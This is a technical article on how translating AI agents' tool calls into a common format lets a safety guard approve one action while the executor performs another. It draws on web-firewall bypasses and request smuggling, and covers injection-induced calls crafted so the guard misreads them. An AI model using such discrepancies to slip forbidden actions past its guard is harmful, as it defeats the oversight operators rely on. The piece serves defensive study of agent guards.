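# Normalization Layers Between AI Agent Frameworks and Safety Checks as an Attack Surface

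## What happens to a tool call between the model and the action?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching files, running programs or changing a booking, and choose its next step from the results. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework or harness, gives it tools, finds its requests to use them (tool calls) in that text, and carries them out. Many developers place a safety check between the tool call and the action. Because frameworks write tool calls in different formats, the check often works from a translation of the call into a common format. The code that translates the calls is a normalization layer. It becomes an attack surface when someone can create a call that looks harmless in translation but does something else when it runs.

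A tool call usually consists of a tool's name and some arguments, and it has no effect by itself. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes a procedure in which the model never executes a function. The application extracts the name and arguments from the model's response and runs the matching code, so something can still stop the action after the model requests it.

The model learns which tools exist from a list that the framework sends along with the conversation. Each entry gives a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments that the tool accepts. An entry for a tool that cancels reservations might look like this:

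```json
{"name": "cancel_reservation",
 "description": "Cancel one reservation by its number",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "reservation_id": {"type": "string"},
     "notify": {"type": "boolean"}},
   "required": ["reservation_id"]}}
```

The schema declares a text reservation number and an optional true-or-false value that sets whether to send the customer a confirmation. It follows the layout of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers, which are programs that offer tools over a network or on the same machine.

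A guard allows or denies each tool call before it runs, and an executor carries out the calls that the guard allows. The guard can be a list of forbidden patterns, a second language model or a person. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server.

### The path of one call

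Suppose a customer asks a travel company's support agent to cancel her own reservation, number 00417, and to confirm by email. The model decides to call `cancel_reservation`. In a deployment that has every optional component, the call then takes this route:

| Component | What it receives | What it does to the call |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's API | Text from the model | Parses it into a structured item with a name, arguments and an ID |
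| Gateway (optional) | That item, in one provider's format | Routes it; may parse it and rewrite it in another format |
| SDK, the provider's code library | An HTTP response | Parses it into objects of the agent's programming language |
| Framework | An object from the SDK | Parses the arguments if they are still text; finds the tool |
| Normalization layer | The framework's call | Rewrites it as a canonical record |
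| Guard | The canonical record | Interprets the record; allows or denies |
| Executor | The framework's call | Rewrites it as a function call, an MCP request or a shell command |
| Tool server or shell | The executor's output | Parses it again and acts |

The guard checks a record of the tool call, not the call itself. If the guard approves, the framework normally runs the call it already holds and logs or discards the record. The AWS guide *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows this arrangement in a few lines of code. Just before a tool runs, the framework triggers a hook, which is code the developer has registered to run at that point. The hook extracts text values from the tool's input and sends them to a separate checking service. If the service rejects them, the hook cancels the call. Otherwise, the framework runs the original call.

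Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, describe such a route as a sequence of hops. At each hop, one side serializes the call (writes it out as text or bytes) and the other parses what arrives. They count five hops for a shell command. The tool serializes the command, the harness wraps it in its own text, the shell parses it, the operating system passes the arguments to a program, and the program parses them by its own rules. A guard that inspects the command as the model wrote it runs before most of these steps.

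In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the arguments arrive as a string that itself contains JSON, the text format in which most of these systems exchange data. After the SDK has parsed the response, the application must therefore parse the arguments a second time, a step that is easy to overlook. OpenAI's sample programs do this with the JSON parser of the language they are written in, whether JavaScript, Python or Go. Different agents may therefore use different parsers for the same call, and two correct parsers can produce different results from the same text.

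The guard can also sit somewhere other than where the table shows it. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends checks in several places. A strict schema constrains the model while it generates the arguments, ordinary schema validation runs just before the tool's own code, and a gateway applies business rules, such as a limit on an amount of money, before the call reaches the system behind it. Using several checks is sensible because each can express rules that the others cannot, but it also means that several components interpret the call separately.

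### Four forms and one record

In OpenAI's current format the cancellation looks like this:

```json
{"type": "function_call",
 "call_id": "call_82",
 "name": "cancel_reservation",
 "arguments": "{\"reservation_id\": \"00417\", \"notify\": true}"}
```

The format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has the arguments as a ready-made object, under a different name:

```json
{"type": "tool_use",
 "id": "toolu_82",
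 "name": "cancel_reservation",
 "input": {"reservation_id": "00417", "notify": true}}
```

If the tool lives on an MCP server, the executor sends an HTTP request. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) prescribes the following shape, apart from a block of metadata left out here for brevity:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: cancel_reservation
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
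Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "cancel_reservation",
            "arguments": {"reservation_id": "00417", "notify": true}}}
```

An agent with access to a command line might do the same job through a program that the company has installed:

```
reservations cancel 00417 --notify
```

These four are only some of the formats in use. Google's Gemini models return an object with the fields `id`, `name` and `args`, while a newer Google interface has a step with `name` and `arguments`. OpenAI also maintains an older interface that nests the name and arguments one level deeper, and offers custom tools that take free text instead of named arguments.

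A normalization layer reduces all of this to one canonical record. No standard fixes its shape, but a plausible one is:

```json
{"tool": "cancel_reservation",
 "arguments": {"reservation_id": "00417", "notify": "true"}}
```

Translating the three JSON forms mostly means renaming fields. Translating the shell command also requires knowledge about one particular program: `reservations cancel` does what `cancel_reservation` does, the bare number is a reservation number, and the presence of `--notify` means true. Somebody has to write this knowledge down and keep it current.

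The normalized record keeps the tool name and arguments, which most policies check, but it may omit much else, most obviously the original bytes. Spacing, field order, escape sequences and repeated fields can all disappear when a parser turns text into a structure. A guard that has only the structure cannot detect that the text could also be parsed another way.

Value types have also changed in the example. `notify` was a boolean in the JSON forms and is now the string "true", because a shell command contains only text and the record had to accommodate it. A layer that instead converted strings of digits into numbers would change reservation 00417 to 417, which might be another person's reservation.

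The call's ID is missing too, and its meaning differs between formats. OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats use it to link a call to its result. Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses it to number a single request, and requires a new number when a client repeats a request to supply input that the server asked for. Without an ID, the approval of one cancellation is indistinguishable from the approval of an identical second one.

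The text of a shell command does not fully determine what the command does. The same line can delete a scratch file in one directory and the only copy of a report in another. Yang and colleagues define a command's action as the program, its arguments in order, the operators that join commands, the standard input, the working directory and the relevant environment (the values a program inherits from whatever started it).

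Anthropic's format puts the agent's stated reason in a separate block of text next to the call, so a layer that copies only the call drops the reason. A standard shell tool has no place for it either, since its only argument is the command. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a harness that adds two required arguments, the type of act and the reason for it, and then compares this declaration with the changes the command made to the workspace. It is not obvious that a guard should see the reason, because the model writes it, and a model influenced by a malicious web page can write a reassuring one. That may be why *EPISTEME*'s harness checks the declaration against effects it has observed itself.

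### Why builders translate at all

Given these losses, a developer might prefer to check every call in its native format, but that means supporting many formats. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an interception layer that covers 14 agent frameworks, nine in Python, four in JavaScript or TypeScript and one in Go. According to the paper, existing agent software usually passes a model's tool calls straight to execution, with no control point that works across frameworks. Logging products record the calls only after they have happened.

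AEGIS modifies the providers' SDKs while the agent is running, so the agent's own code doesn't change. When a response contains a tool call, the modified SDK extracts the tool's name and arguments, sends them to a central service and suspends execution. The service, a guard in the sense used here, collects every text value in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 values. It treats a call that exceeds a limit as suspicious. It then compares the collected text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks and access to sensitive files, and applies the operator's policies. The service allows low-risk and medium-risk calls, blocks calls that violate a policy, and holds high-risk and critical-risk calls for up to five minutes for human review.

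Writing seven categories of check separately for 14 frameworks would produce 98 pieces of code to keep consistent. A common form needs 14 adapters and seven sets of patterns, or 21 pieces. A new rule takes effect in every framework at once, and an auditor has one policy to read. AEGIS also gives the content of the arguments priority over the tool's name when it classifies a call, which helps when frameworks give similar tools different names or when someone renames a dangerous one.

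Yuan and colleagues report that AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in their test suite. It raised a false alarm on six of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model needs to respond. These are good results for a practical tool, but the developers assembled the suite from known techniques. The evaluation also did not test whether the text the guard receives matches what each of the 14 frameworks then executes, and the whole arrangement depends on that match.

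### When the check fails

The failure has a compact definition. Let *b* be the input, the call as it stands before guard and executor go their separate ways. Let *g*(*b*) be the action that the guard takes it to be, after all translation and parsing on the guard's side, and *e*(*b*) the action that the executor carries out. A policy *P* assigns "allow" or "deny" to every action. The check fails when

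*P*(*g*(*b*)) = allow, but *P*(*e*(*b*)) = deny.

This requires a difference between *g*(*b*) and *e*(*b*), but not every difference is enough. Suppose the policy is that customers may cancel only their own reservations. If the guard reads `notify` as true and the executor reads it as false, the customer misses an email, but the policy isn't violated. If the guard reads 00417 and the executor reads 417, the agent may cancel a stranger's booking with the guard's approval. If the guard instead denies a call that the policy allows, it causes delay and frustration but lets no forbidden call through. If the guard reads a harmful call correctly and the policy permits it, the fault is in the policy.

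The definition compares actions because different texts can mean the same thing. When Yang and colleagues built a method for detecting changed calls, plain string comparison marked 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed, so they used the receiving component's own parser instead. Their property, intent-execution correspondence, holds when the executed action matches the action that the emitted call denotes under the tool's contract. The property doesn't cover guards, so a call can arrive exactly as the model wrote it and still pass a guard that misread it.

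MCP has a rule against one case of this failure. The request shown earlier contains the tool's name in both an HTTP header and the body, so that gateways can route calls without parsing the body. A server that processes the body must reject any request in which the two names differ. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP standardization*, the proposal that introduced the headers, explains that otherwise a gateway might base its decision on the header while the server executes the body.

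The protection depends on the server's comparison, which servers on older versions of the protocol are not required to make. The proposal therefore advises gateways that enforce policy on these headers to reject requests under older versions. It also forbids treating header values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions. In announcing the release in July, Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote less cautiously that gateways could "route and authorize on headers directly". A developer who read only the announcement could trust the header too much.

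Translation can also defeat a check when no component misreads its input. A translation *t* can map two calls with different effects, *c*₁ and *c*₂, to the same record, so that *t*(*c*₁) = *t*(*c*₂). The guard's decision depends only on the record, so it must give both calls the same answer. If the policy allows one call and denies the other, the guard will be wrong about one of them whatever its rules, because it must either allow both or block both.

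Such pairs can occur in ordinary tool calls. The command `reservations cancel 00417 --notify` might act on a test database or the live one, depending on an environment value that the record omits. Tool names can also create such pairs, because a name in MCP is supposed to be unique only within a single server. Two servers may both offer a tool named `search`, and a record that keeps only the bare name does not distinguish them. Model Context Protocol suggests that clients add a prefix for the server, and warns that the name a server gives itself is unreliable. Both cases require a fuller record. Having the guard and executor share one parse removes disagreements between parsers, but does not supply information missing from that parse.

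Both failures differ from prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the model follows as an instruction. Prompt injection changes what the model decides, but the resulting malicious call may still be legible, and a guard that reads it correctly has a fair chance of denying it, a chance that a translation failure removes. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction by treating the emitted call as the intent, whatever the user wanted, so that they can tell a change on the path from a mistake by the model. An attacker can combine prompt injection with a translation failure by using an injection to make the model write a call in a form that the guard misreads.

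Several parties can influence a tool call. People who write content that the agent reads, such as web pages, emails and documents, can affect which arguments the model writes and how it writes them. AWS points out that such content can reach an agent through tool results before any check on the model's input has been applied to it. Operators of tool servers supply the names, descriptions and schemas that the model uses to compose its calls. They also supply annotations about how a tool behaves, which MCP clients must treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

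Intermediaries have the most direct access to a tool call because it passes through their software. A routing service sits between the agent and the model, so it can rewrite a call before the guard receives it. One example is the service in OpenRouter's *Tool calling with the Agent SDK*, which has developers define their tools in OpenAI's format. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted and their own SDK layer and checking service as trusted, and they exclude calls that bypass the SDK.

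## What did web application firewalls show about checking a translated copy?

Long before AI agents existed, website owners relied on guards that check a parsed copy of each request. One such guard, the web application firewall (WAF), inspects requests before the application receives them and blocks those that look like attacks. Owners install a WAF because the application may contain flaws they haven't found or can't fix quickly.

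*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev et al., 2025) describes how a typical web application firewall works. The firewall parses the request and extracts fields such as headers, cookies, URL parameters and parts of the body. It then applies rules that each specify a field, a comparison, a value and an action. For example, a rule might block requests where a certain parameter contains a command to delete a database table. Before applying the rules, firewalls commonly normalize the extracted values, for instance by decoding special characters and ignoring capitalization, so that one rule covers many spellings. If no rule matches, the firewall forwards the original request, and the application parses it again with its own code.

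In the notation used earlier, the firewall applies its policy to *g*(*b*), its own interpretation of the request, and then passes on *b*. The application acts on *e*(*b*), and nothing in the design makes *e*(*b*) equal to *g*(*b*).

### From network monitors to request smuggling

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, analysed this weakness in a related product, the network intrusion detection system. This kind of monitor copies the packets that cross a network and raises an alarm when they contain a known attack. It has to predict from the packets alone how the receiving computer will behave, and it can be wrong in two ways. In an insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiving computer rejects. The monitor's copy of the conversation then contains extra data, which can break up the string that would have triggered the alarm. In an evasion, the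 receiving computer accepts data that the monitor misses. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products, and all four were vulnerable to every class of attack in the paper.

A more accurate parser would have helped only in part. Even a monitor with a complete list of the operating systems on its network can't tell from a packet whether the receiving computer has run out of memory and will discard it. An agent's guard similarly lacks information when the effect of a shell command depends on the directory it runs in. Because intrusion detection systems only observe traffic, they also "fail open", meaning that traffic continues unprotected if an attacker crashes them. A WAF sits in the path of the traffic, so it can refuse whatever it cannot process, although many don't.

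A similar problem appeared on the web in 2005. A web request often passes through several programs, such as a cache, a load balancer and a firewall, before it reaches the application. If two of them disagree about where one request ends and the next begins, an attacker can hide one request inside another. The firewall then checks one harmless request, while the application receives two. This technique is called request smuggling, and according to *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020* (Klein, 2020), it was invented by Klein, Chaim Linhart, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin. The announcement, *A new whitepaper by Watchfire* (Segal, 2005), lists several possible consequences and calls the ability to bypass a web application firewall the most serious.

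Few people followed this up until James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger did in 2019. In *HTTP Desync Attacks*, he attributes the neglect to the technique's reputation for being difficult and for harming bystanders. Websites had meanwhile become more exposed, because their front-end servers now commonly sent many users' requests to the back end over a single connection. Kettle got into the systems of numerous companies that invite such tests and earned more than $70,000 in rewards. He says each parsing quirk he used is harmless if both servers have it but a major threat if only one does. Testing either server alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

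*HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) adds two more kinds of disagreement, over the path of the requested page and over the name of the host that should supply it. Servers can disagree in these ways about an unaltered message, so a cryptographic signature, which proves that nobody has altered the message, doesn't prevent the disagreement. In the paper's proposed defence, each server attaches a record of how it parsed the sensitive parts of a request, and the next server closes the connection if its own result differs. The team built prototypes for five widely used proxy technologies. MCP's rule that a server must compare the tool name in the header with the one in the body is similar, but the client writes the header, and no record shows how a gateway parsed the body.

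Web engineers still disagree about how to end request smuggling. PortSwigger's *The Desync Endgame Begins* argues that researchers consistently bypassed the mitigations vendors spent six years deploying. PortSwigger wants websites to replace HTTP/1.1 with HTTP/2 between the proxy and the application, because HTTP/2 leaves little room for ambiguity about a message's length. It considers HTTP/1.1 low-risk between visitors and the edge server, where different users rarely share a connection, and warns that upgrading only that part of the path is not enough. It also advises against relying on a WAF, and reports that some WAFs have introduced request smuggling flaws into otherwise secure systems. *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* (Matykiewicz, 2025) reports Kettle's view that reliably determining the boundaries between HTTP/1.1 requests is close to impossible in practice.

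Amos Jeffries, a developer of the Squid proxy, calls the research a list of theoretical flaws that might occur if one program on the path is badly designed (*What about http 1 must die?*, 2025). He points out that following the standard prevents a number of them. But a website is safe only if every program on the path follows it, and the owner seldom controls them all. Jeffries also thinks the time to stop sending HTTP/1 is approaching fast. Even then, as Topcuoglu and colleagues note, programs using the newer versions can still interpret paths and hosts differently.

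### Parse trees and a repeated key

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, gave a general account of such failures, which became known as language-theoretic security. They treat the valid inputs of a program as a formal language, defined by a grammar. A parser turns an input into a parse tree, a structure that shows which pieces belong together. To find dangerous differences between two implementations of a format, the researcher feeds both the same input and lists every point at which their trees diverge. If *E* is the sender's encoding and *D* the receiver's decoding, the search is for a message *M* such that

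*D*(*E*(*M*)) ≠ *M*,

where each side's version is valid for that side and the receiver does something that the original message would not have caused.

The paper also covers translation between formats, in which a sender encodes a message in one format, an intermediary transforms it into another, and the receiver decodes the result. Sassaman and colleagues call a discrepancy that arises this way a first-order parse tree differential, and the concept extends to any number of translations. A normalization layer for tool calls translates the guard's copy of a call but not the executor's, so the guard and executor could interpret the call differently even if all the parsers were identical.

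Proving that the guard's parser and the executor's are equivalent would be reassuring. An algorithm can decide whether they are equivalent if their grammars are deterministic context-free, which roughly means that a parser with a simple stack never has to choose between two interpretations. For more powerful grammars, there is generally no algorithm that can decide every case. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that a monitor that replicates the computation of a vulnerable program replaces one undecidable problem with another, which is "hardly an improvement in the long run". This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because undecidability rules out a general procedure but not a proof for a particular pair of parsers. The difficulty also disappears if both components use the result of a single parse.

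Even a simple grammar doesn't guarantee that two parsers will agree. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith trace 18 examples to their causes and find that many don't fit the 2011 model. Sometimes both parsers accept invalid input. Two programs can also build the same tree but act differently because one attaches a meaning to a field that the other ignores. In another case, a proxy and the server behind it used different rules to convert web addresses to a canonical form, which let an attacker reach a forbidden resource. A canonical form therefore offers little protection if two components each compute their own. Ali and Smith add that many programs scatter their parsing throughout the code and never produce a tree to compare.

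Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) documents a failure in parsing JSON, the format of most tool calls. CouchDB, a database, had two JSON parsers, one written in Erlang and one in JavaScript. The JSON standard recommends but doesn't require that each name in an object be unique, and it doesn't specify which value to use when a name is repeated. In that case, CouchDB's parsers returned different values. Users weren't allowed to assign themselves roles, but when a new user's record listed roles twice, CouchDB checked one list when the record was written and used the other for later permission checks. An ordinary user could therefore become an administrator. CouchDB rated the flaw critical, and combined with a second flaw, it let such a user run arbitrary commands on the server.

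CouchDB fixed the vulnerability by making the Erlang parser choose the same value as the JavaScript parser, but the database still had two parsers that could differ in other ways. Rejecting records with repeated names would have removed the ambiguity, but it might have broken software that produced them. npm, the company behind a large registry of JavaScript packages, used CouchDB and recalls that the project urged it to update without disclosing the details. The guard and the executor were parts of the same project's product, so common ownership alone does not keep two parsers consistent.

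### How WAFFLED bypassed the firewalls

Akhavani and colleagues set out to find such differences between WAFs and web applications automatically. They tested five firewalls: AWS WAF, Cloudflare, Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure WAF and the open-source ModSecurity. They placed small applications behind the firewalls, built with Laravel, Spring Boot, Gin, Flask, FastAPI, Express and the HTTP module of Node.js. The paper lists the number of frameworks as six in one place and seven in another, presumably because the HTTP module is not really a framework. The firewalls ran with default settings. The applications used each framework's own parser, or a popular third-party parser if the framework had none for a format.

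The requests came from a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs. The team wrote grammars, based on the Internet standards, for JSON, XML and multipart form data, which browsers use to upload files. Each request contained a familiar attack, such as a database command or a script that would run in a visitor's browser. The fuzzer changed only the text around the attack. The firewalls' standard rules had blocked these attacks in preliminary tests, so when one got through, the firewall had probably parsed the request wrongly or not at all.

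A bypass counted only if the application parsed the request successfully and the attack appeared in the result. Most of the firewalls let through malformed requests that they couldn't parse. If getting past the firewall had been enough, more than half of the altered requests could have counted, including many that the application couldn't parse either.

The fuzzer sent 373,670 requests. After the team had discarded redundant changes and kept the smallest alteration that worked, 1,207 unique bypasses remained:

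| Format | Unique bypasses | Classes | Where the discrepancies arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 557 | 5 | Declared format; field names and the marks around them |
| Multipart | 351 | 12 | Boundaries between parts; headers inside parts; spacing and line ends |
| XML | 299 | 7 | Document declarations; misplaced or additional elements; declared format |

The total counts combinations of a firewall and a framework, so one error in a firewall's parser may be counted several times. The 24 classes better indicate how many distinct problems there were. Every framework accepted at least one bypass. The results show no bypasses for AWS WAF, although the abstract attributes them to all five firewalls. The paper treats the AWS WAF result as evidence that careful parsing can prevent bypasses. These results are for default configurations in 2024. The vendors of the bypassed firewalls acknowledged the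 reports, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rule set.

JSON produced the most bypasses although it is by far the simplest of the three formats, which shows that parsers can handle malformed input differently even when the grammar is small. The number of bypasses also depends on what the fuzzer tried and on which firewalls and frameworks handle each format, so it doesn't measure how dangerous JSON is.

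The team also tested whether an attacker could choose the format of a request. It took 100 password-reset pages from high-ranking websites and excluded about half, for instance because they were not in English or displayed a CAPTCHA. More than two thirds of the remaining forms used URL encoding, the ordinary format for short web forms, and only two used multipart. When the researchers converted the URL-encoded requests to multipart, more than 90% of the websites responded the same way. An attacker could therefore often switch to a format that the firewall parses badly, even if the website's own forms never use it. The percentage comes from roughly 35 password-reset forms, so it is only a rough indication for the web as a whole.

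*WAFFLED* proposes a remedy called HTTP-Normalizer, a proxy in front of the firewall. It parses a multipart body with a strict parser generated from the standards' grammar, keeps only the necessary parts, and writes a new body from them. It rejects bodies that are malformed or use deprecated features. Unlike an ordinary WAF, the proxy forwards the rewritten request, so the firewall and the application both receive the cleaned version instead of the attacker's original.

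In the evaluation, the proxy accepted a set of valid bodies from the test suites of three other software projects. The researchers then sent it 63 known bypasses covering all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. This is strong evidence that the method stops known multipart bypasses. The abstract makes the broader claim that the proxy stops every bypass in the paper, but the proxy doesn't process JSON or XML.

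Akhavani and colleagues also chose not to fuzz the proxy. They argue that the firewall would block any new request that got through the proxy, since that request was not among the bypasses they had found. This assumes that their original search found every bypass, and Ali and Smith point out that fuzzing cannot establish this.

### The dispute over tolerant parsing

Many of these discrepancies exist because programmers deliberately write software that accepts imperfect input. The tradition goes back to Jon Postel, who edited early Internet standards. His 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol advises that an implementation be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior", because people might interpret the specification differently. This tolerance let independently written programs work together before the standards were complete, and many engineers credit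 it with much of the Internet's success.

Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), argue that engineers have applied this principle too broadly. They object to software that silently accepts input whose handling the specification doesn't define, or that guesses what the sender meant, but not to software that survives bugs and attacks. If popular programs tolerate an error, other programmers have no reason to fix it, and anyone who writes a compatible program later has to tolerate it too. For example, some widely deployed servers dropped encrypted connections when the opening message ended in a certain valid way, so client developers had to arrange every opening message to avoid that ending.

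Thomson and Schinazi propose that engineers maintain protocols actively by reporting ambiguities, revising the specification, updating the software, and responding to unspecified input with an explicit error. They accept that this works only where people can update their software, and that temporary workarounds may be necessary elsewhere. They would also allow flexibility in formats that people write by hand, such as web pages, if the specification defines exactly how to handle each variation. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that the advice applies in all situations.

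The document is mainly about keeping programs compatible, but its argument is stronger for security, and it notes that the consequences are especially acute where security depends on agreement about meaning. If a tolerant application guesses wrongly what an input means, it may only inconvenience a user, but a tolerant guard that guesses approves one interpretation while the executor may act on another. A guard can reject ambiguous input even when the executor would accept it, though this blocks some legitimate requests. *WAFFLED* acknowledges this drawback and does not blame the vendors, whose customers may depend on irregular requests. Jeffries describes an intermediate approach in Squid, a lenient mode that tolerates broken input only when the proxy can repair it with essentially no change in behaviour. For a guard, such a repair is safe only if the executor receives the repaired version.

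### How far the analogy holds for agents

Agent software also parses the same input twice. In the AWS example described earlier, the hook sends extracted text to a checking service, and the framework then runs the original call, much as a WAF forwards the original request. MCP calls to remote servers also travel over HTTP, so a server behind a proxy that reuses HTTP/1.1 connections is exposed to ordinary request smuggling, regardless of the agent's guard.

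The five firewalls in *WAFFLED* had blocked the standard attacks, but four of them then let the same attacks through when the rest of the request was changed. A high score on known attacks, such as that of the interception layer AEGIS, is therefore little evidence that a guard parses calls the way the executor does. The more informative test is to send varied calls through both the guard and the executor and compare how each parses them.

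The numbers don't apply directly to agents. A web attacker chooses every byte of a request, whereas someone who plants instructions in a web page has to induce a model to write the call. Many of the malformed requests in *WAFFLED* would probably not survive the provider's API, which rebuilds the call in its own format. But this rebuilding protects mainly the outer structure of a call. The text inside an argument, such as a shell command, passes through largely as the model wrote it. A compromised intermediary can also alter the bytes without involving the model. Even without an attacker, models vary their wording and may try another form after a denial, so an agent could accidentally find a gap that a web attacker would have to search for.

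Agent software has newer and more numerous formats than the web. *WAFFLED* covered three formats and 35 combinations of firewall and framework, while AEGIS alone supports 14 agent frameworks, each with its own versions and libraries. This variety makes discrepancies more likely and exhaustive testing harder, but fewer old programs depend on each quirk. Thomson and Schinazi argue that early implementations have a particular duty to follow specifications closely, since later ones copy whatever the early ones accept. Developers of agent frameworks can still choose strictness fairly easily, and the persistence of HTTP/1.1 ten years after its successor appeared suggests that the choice becomes much harder later.

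An agent's operator also has an advantage over a WAF vendor because the operator often knows every tool and can fix each tool's exact schema. A general-purpose firewall has to protect applications its vendor knows nothing about, so it mostly searches for signs of known attacks. The guard for `cancel_reservation` can instead require one reservation number, allow at most one true-or-false value, and reject everything else. This is far easier than listing everything a malicious request might contain.

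Schema validation still has two limits. It normally runs after parsing, when the parser may already have dropped a repeated field, so an operator who wants to reject repeated fields needs a parser that reports them. A tight schema also helps only if the tool is narrow, and the usual shell tool's schema permits every command the shell can run.

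## What does translation change when nobody is attacking?

A tool call can change on its way to a program even when nobody intends it to. People who type commands by hand had this problem long before agents did. PowerShell, a Windows shell, parses a command by its own rules before passing it to the program, which may treat quotation marks differently. A writer for Microsoft (2011) admitted to sometimes spending several hours finding a command line that worked for a single program. A person usually notices the failure and tries another spelling. An agent may do the same, but it often gets no sign that anything went wrong.

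Bug reports give a rough idea of how common such trouble is. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bug reports about three coding agents, and 25% concerned the stage that executes commands. But users report only the failures they notice, so Yang and colleagues replayed tool calls from real work and recorded what arrived at the other end.

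### Observing a call without running it

Yang and colleagues name the five hops described earlier, in order: tool serialization, the host wrapper (the text the harness puts around the command), the shell parse, the process interface (where the operating system passes the arguments to a program), and the target parser (that program's own parser). Let *a* be the action the model's call denotes, and *r*ᵢ the action the receiver at hop *i* parses. The first divergence is the smallest *i* for which *r*ᵢ ≠ *a*. Yang and colleagues call a change silent if the result returned to the agent contains neither an error flag nor a message about parsing or quoting.

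The researchers replaced whatever would have executed each command with a small piece of code, called a witness, that records what arrives and executes nothing. The harness still launches the command as usual. Running the old calls again could delete files a second time, and the results would differ once the files had changed. For Bash, a widely used shell, the witness sits in a start-up file that Bash can read before it runs a command. For other programs, a stand-in lists the arguments it receives. For tools with named arguments, the witness records the values that reach the tool's function.

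The next step is to decide whether the received call still means the same thing. Comparing strings gives the false alarms mentioned earlier because a shell treats some different spellings as the same word, so Yang and colleagues run each text through the receiver's own parser and compare the results. For Bash, the results are the operators, the words and any embedded blocks of text. For a program, they are the list of arguments. A general-purpose parser would have been a poor substitute because it could interpret the text differently from the receiver, as a guard can.

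To test the method, the team altered command texts to produce 297 variants. Bash executed 262 of them differently from the original, and the comparison detected all 262. The team then injected 168 faults at known hops. Thirty of them changed what the program received, and the method named the right hop for all 30 and raised no alarm for the other 138.

The changes come about through four mechanisms:

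| Mechanism | What happens | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Quote consumption | A second parse removes quotation marks that belonged to the text | `print("hello")` arrives as `print(hello)` |
| Re-expansion | A receiver replaces literal text that looks like a variable or a shorthand | A note that mentions a variable's name arrives with the variable's value |
| Truncation | A hop cuts the text at a length limit or a line break; the same fault can merge pairs of backslashes | Only the first line of a three-line script arrives |
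| Arity change | A hop splits one argument into several or drops an empty one | The name `Ms Lee` arrives as two arguments |

In the `print` example, Python looks for a variable called `hello` and complains that it doesn't exist, although the model never referred to one.

### How often calls changed

The main collection contains 47,828 shell calls that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, made on Windows in 261 sessions. The sessions come from 11 weeks of ordinary work by six developers at one company. Most calls are too simple to go wrong, so Yang and colleagues selected 11,982 "exposed" calls based on their text. A Bash call counted as exposed if it contained an embedded block of text, a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call counted if it gave a program a fixed argument that was empty or contained a double quotation mark, a backslash or a space.

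Translation changed 1,199 of the 11,982 exposed calls (10.0%). That is about 2.5% of all calls, which is the better measure of how often an agent's everyday calls go wrong. The way Claude Code starts Bash changed 902 of 7,491 exposed calls (12.0%), and the PowerShell launches changed 297 of 4,491 (6.6%).

In the Bash calls, the host wrapper either merged pairs of backslashes or cut the command short. Before the researchers installed a repair, 663 calls with merged backslashes had run. In 535 of these (80.7%), the wrong action ran and the agent received no error. All 11 cut calls that had run failed with an error. A likely reason is that cutting a command tends to leave a quotation mark open, which a parser rejects, while a command with one fewer backslash usually still parses.

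The 10.0% rate is too low for this company, because the replay used the shortest wrapper the harness generates, and longer wrappers in the real sessions cut additional commands. The rate may be too high for other teams. Two outside developers contributed 657 exposed calls on Windows, and only seven changed, all silently. The rate evidently depends heavily on what a team has its agents write.

All ten harnesses in the study changed at least one call, at the host wrapper, the shell parse or the process interface. On Linux, however, when a harness passed the command to its shell as an argument, the command always arrived as written. This held for 1,779 calls from four harnesses, 4,012 calls by nine developers and 161,214 calls from the outside developers.

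Calls changed on Linux too when a harness processed the command before Bash parsed it, for instance by splitting and rejoining it or by typing it into an interactive terminal. Yang and colleagues examined 4,434 public benchmark trials of two agents that type their commands. Of the 245 batches of keystrokes that contained a character the terminal might interpret, 186 changed.

A command can also start a second shell, for example on a remote machine, and that shell parses the text again. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of one such extra parser. The researchers took stored model replies to 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact text to a file, and ran each reply twice, once directly and once through an added shell that received the text without proper escaping. The added shell lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight model configurations.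 When the researchers escaped the text correctly, all 448 outcomes matched the direct runs, so an extra translation does no harm if the escaping is correct.

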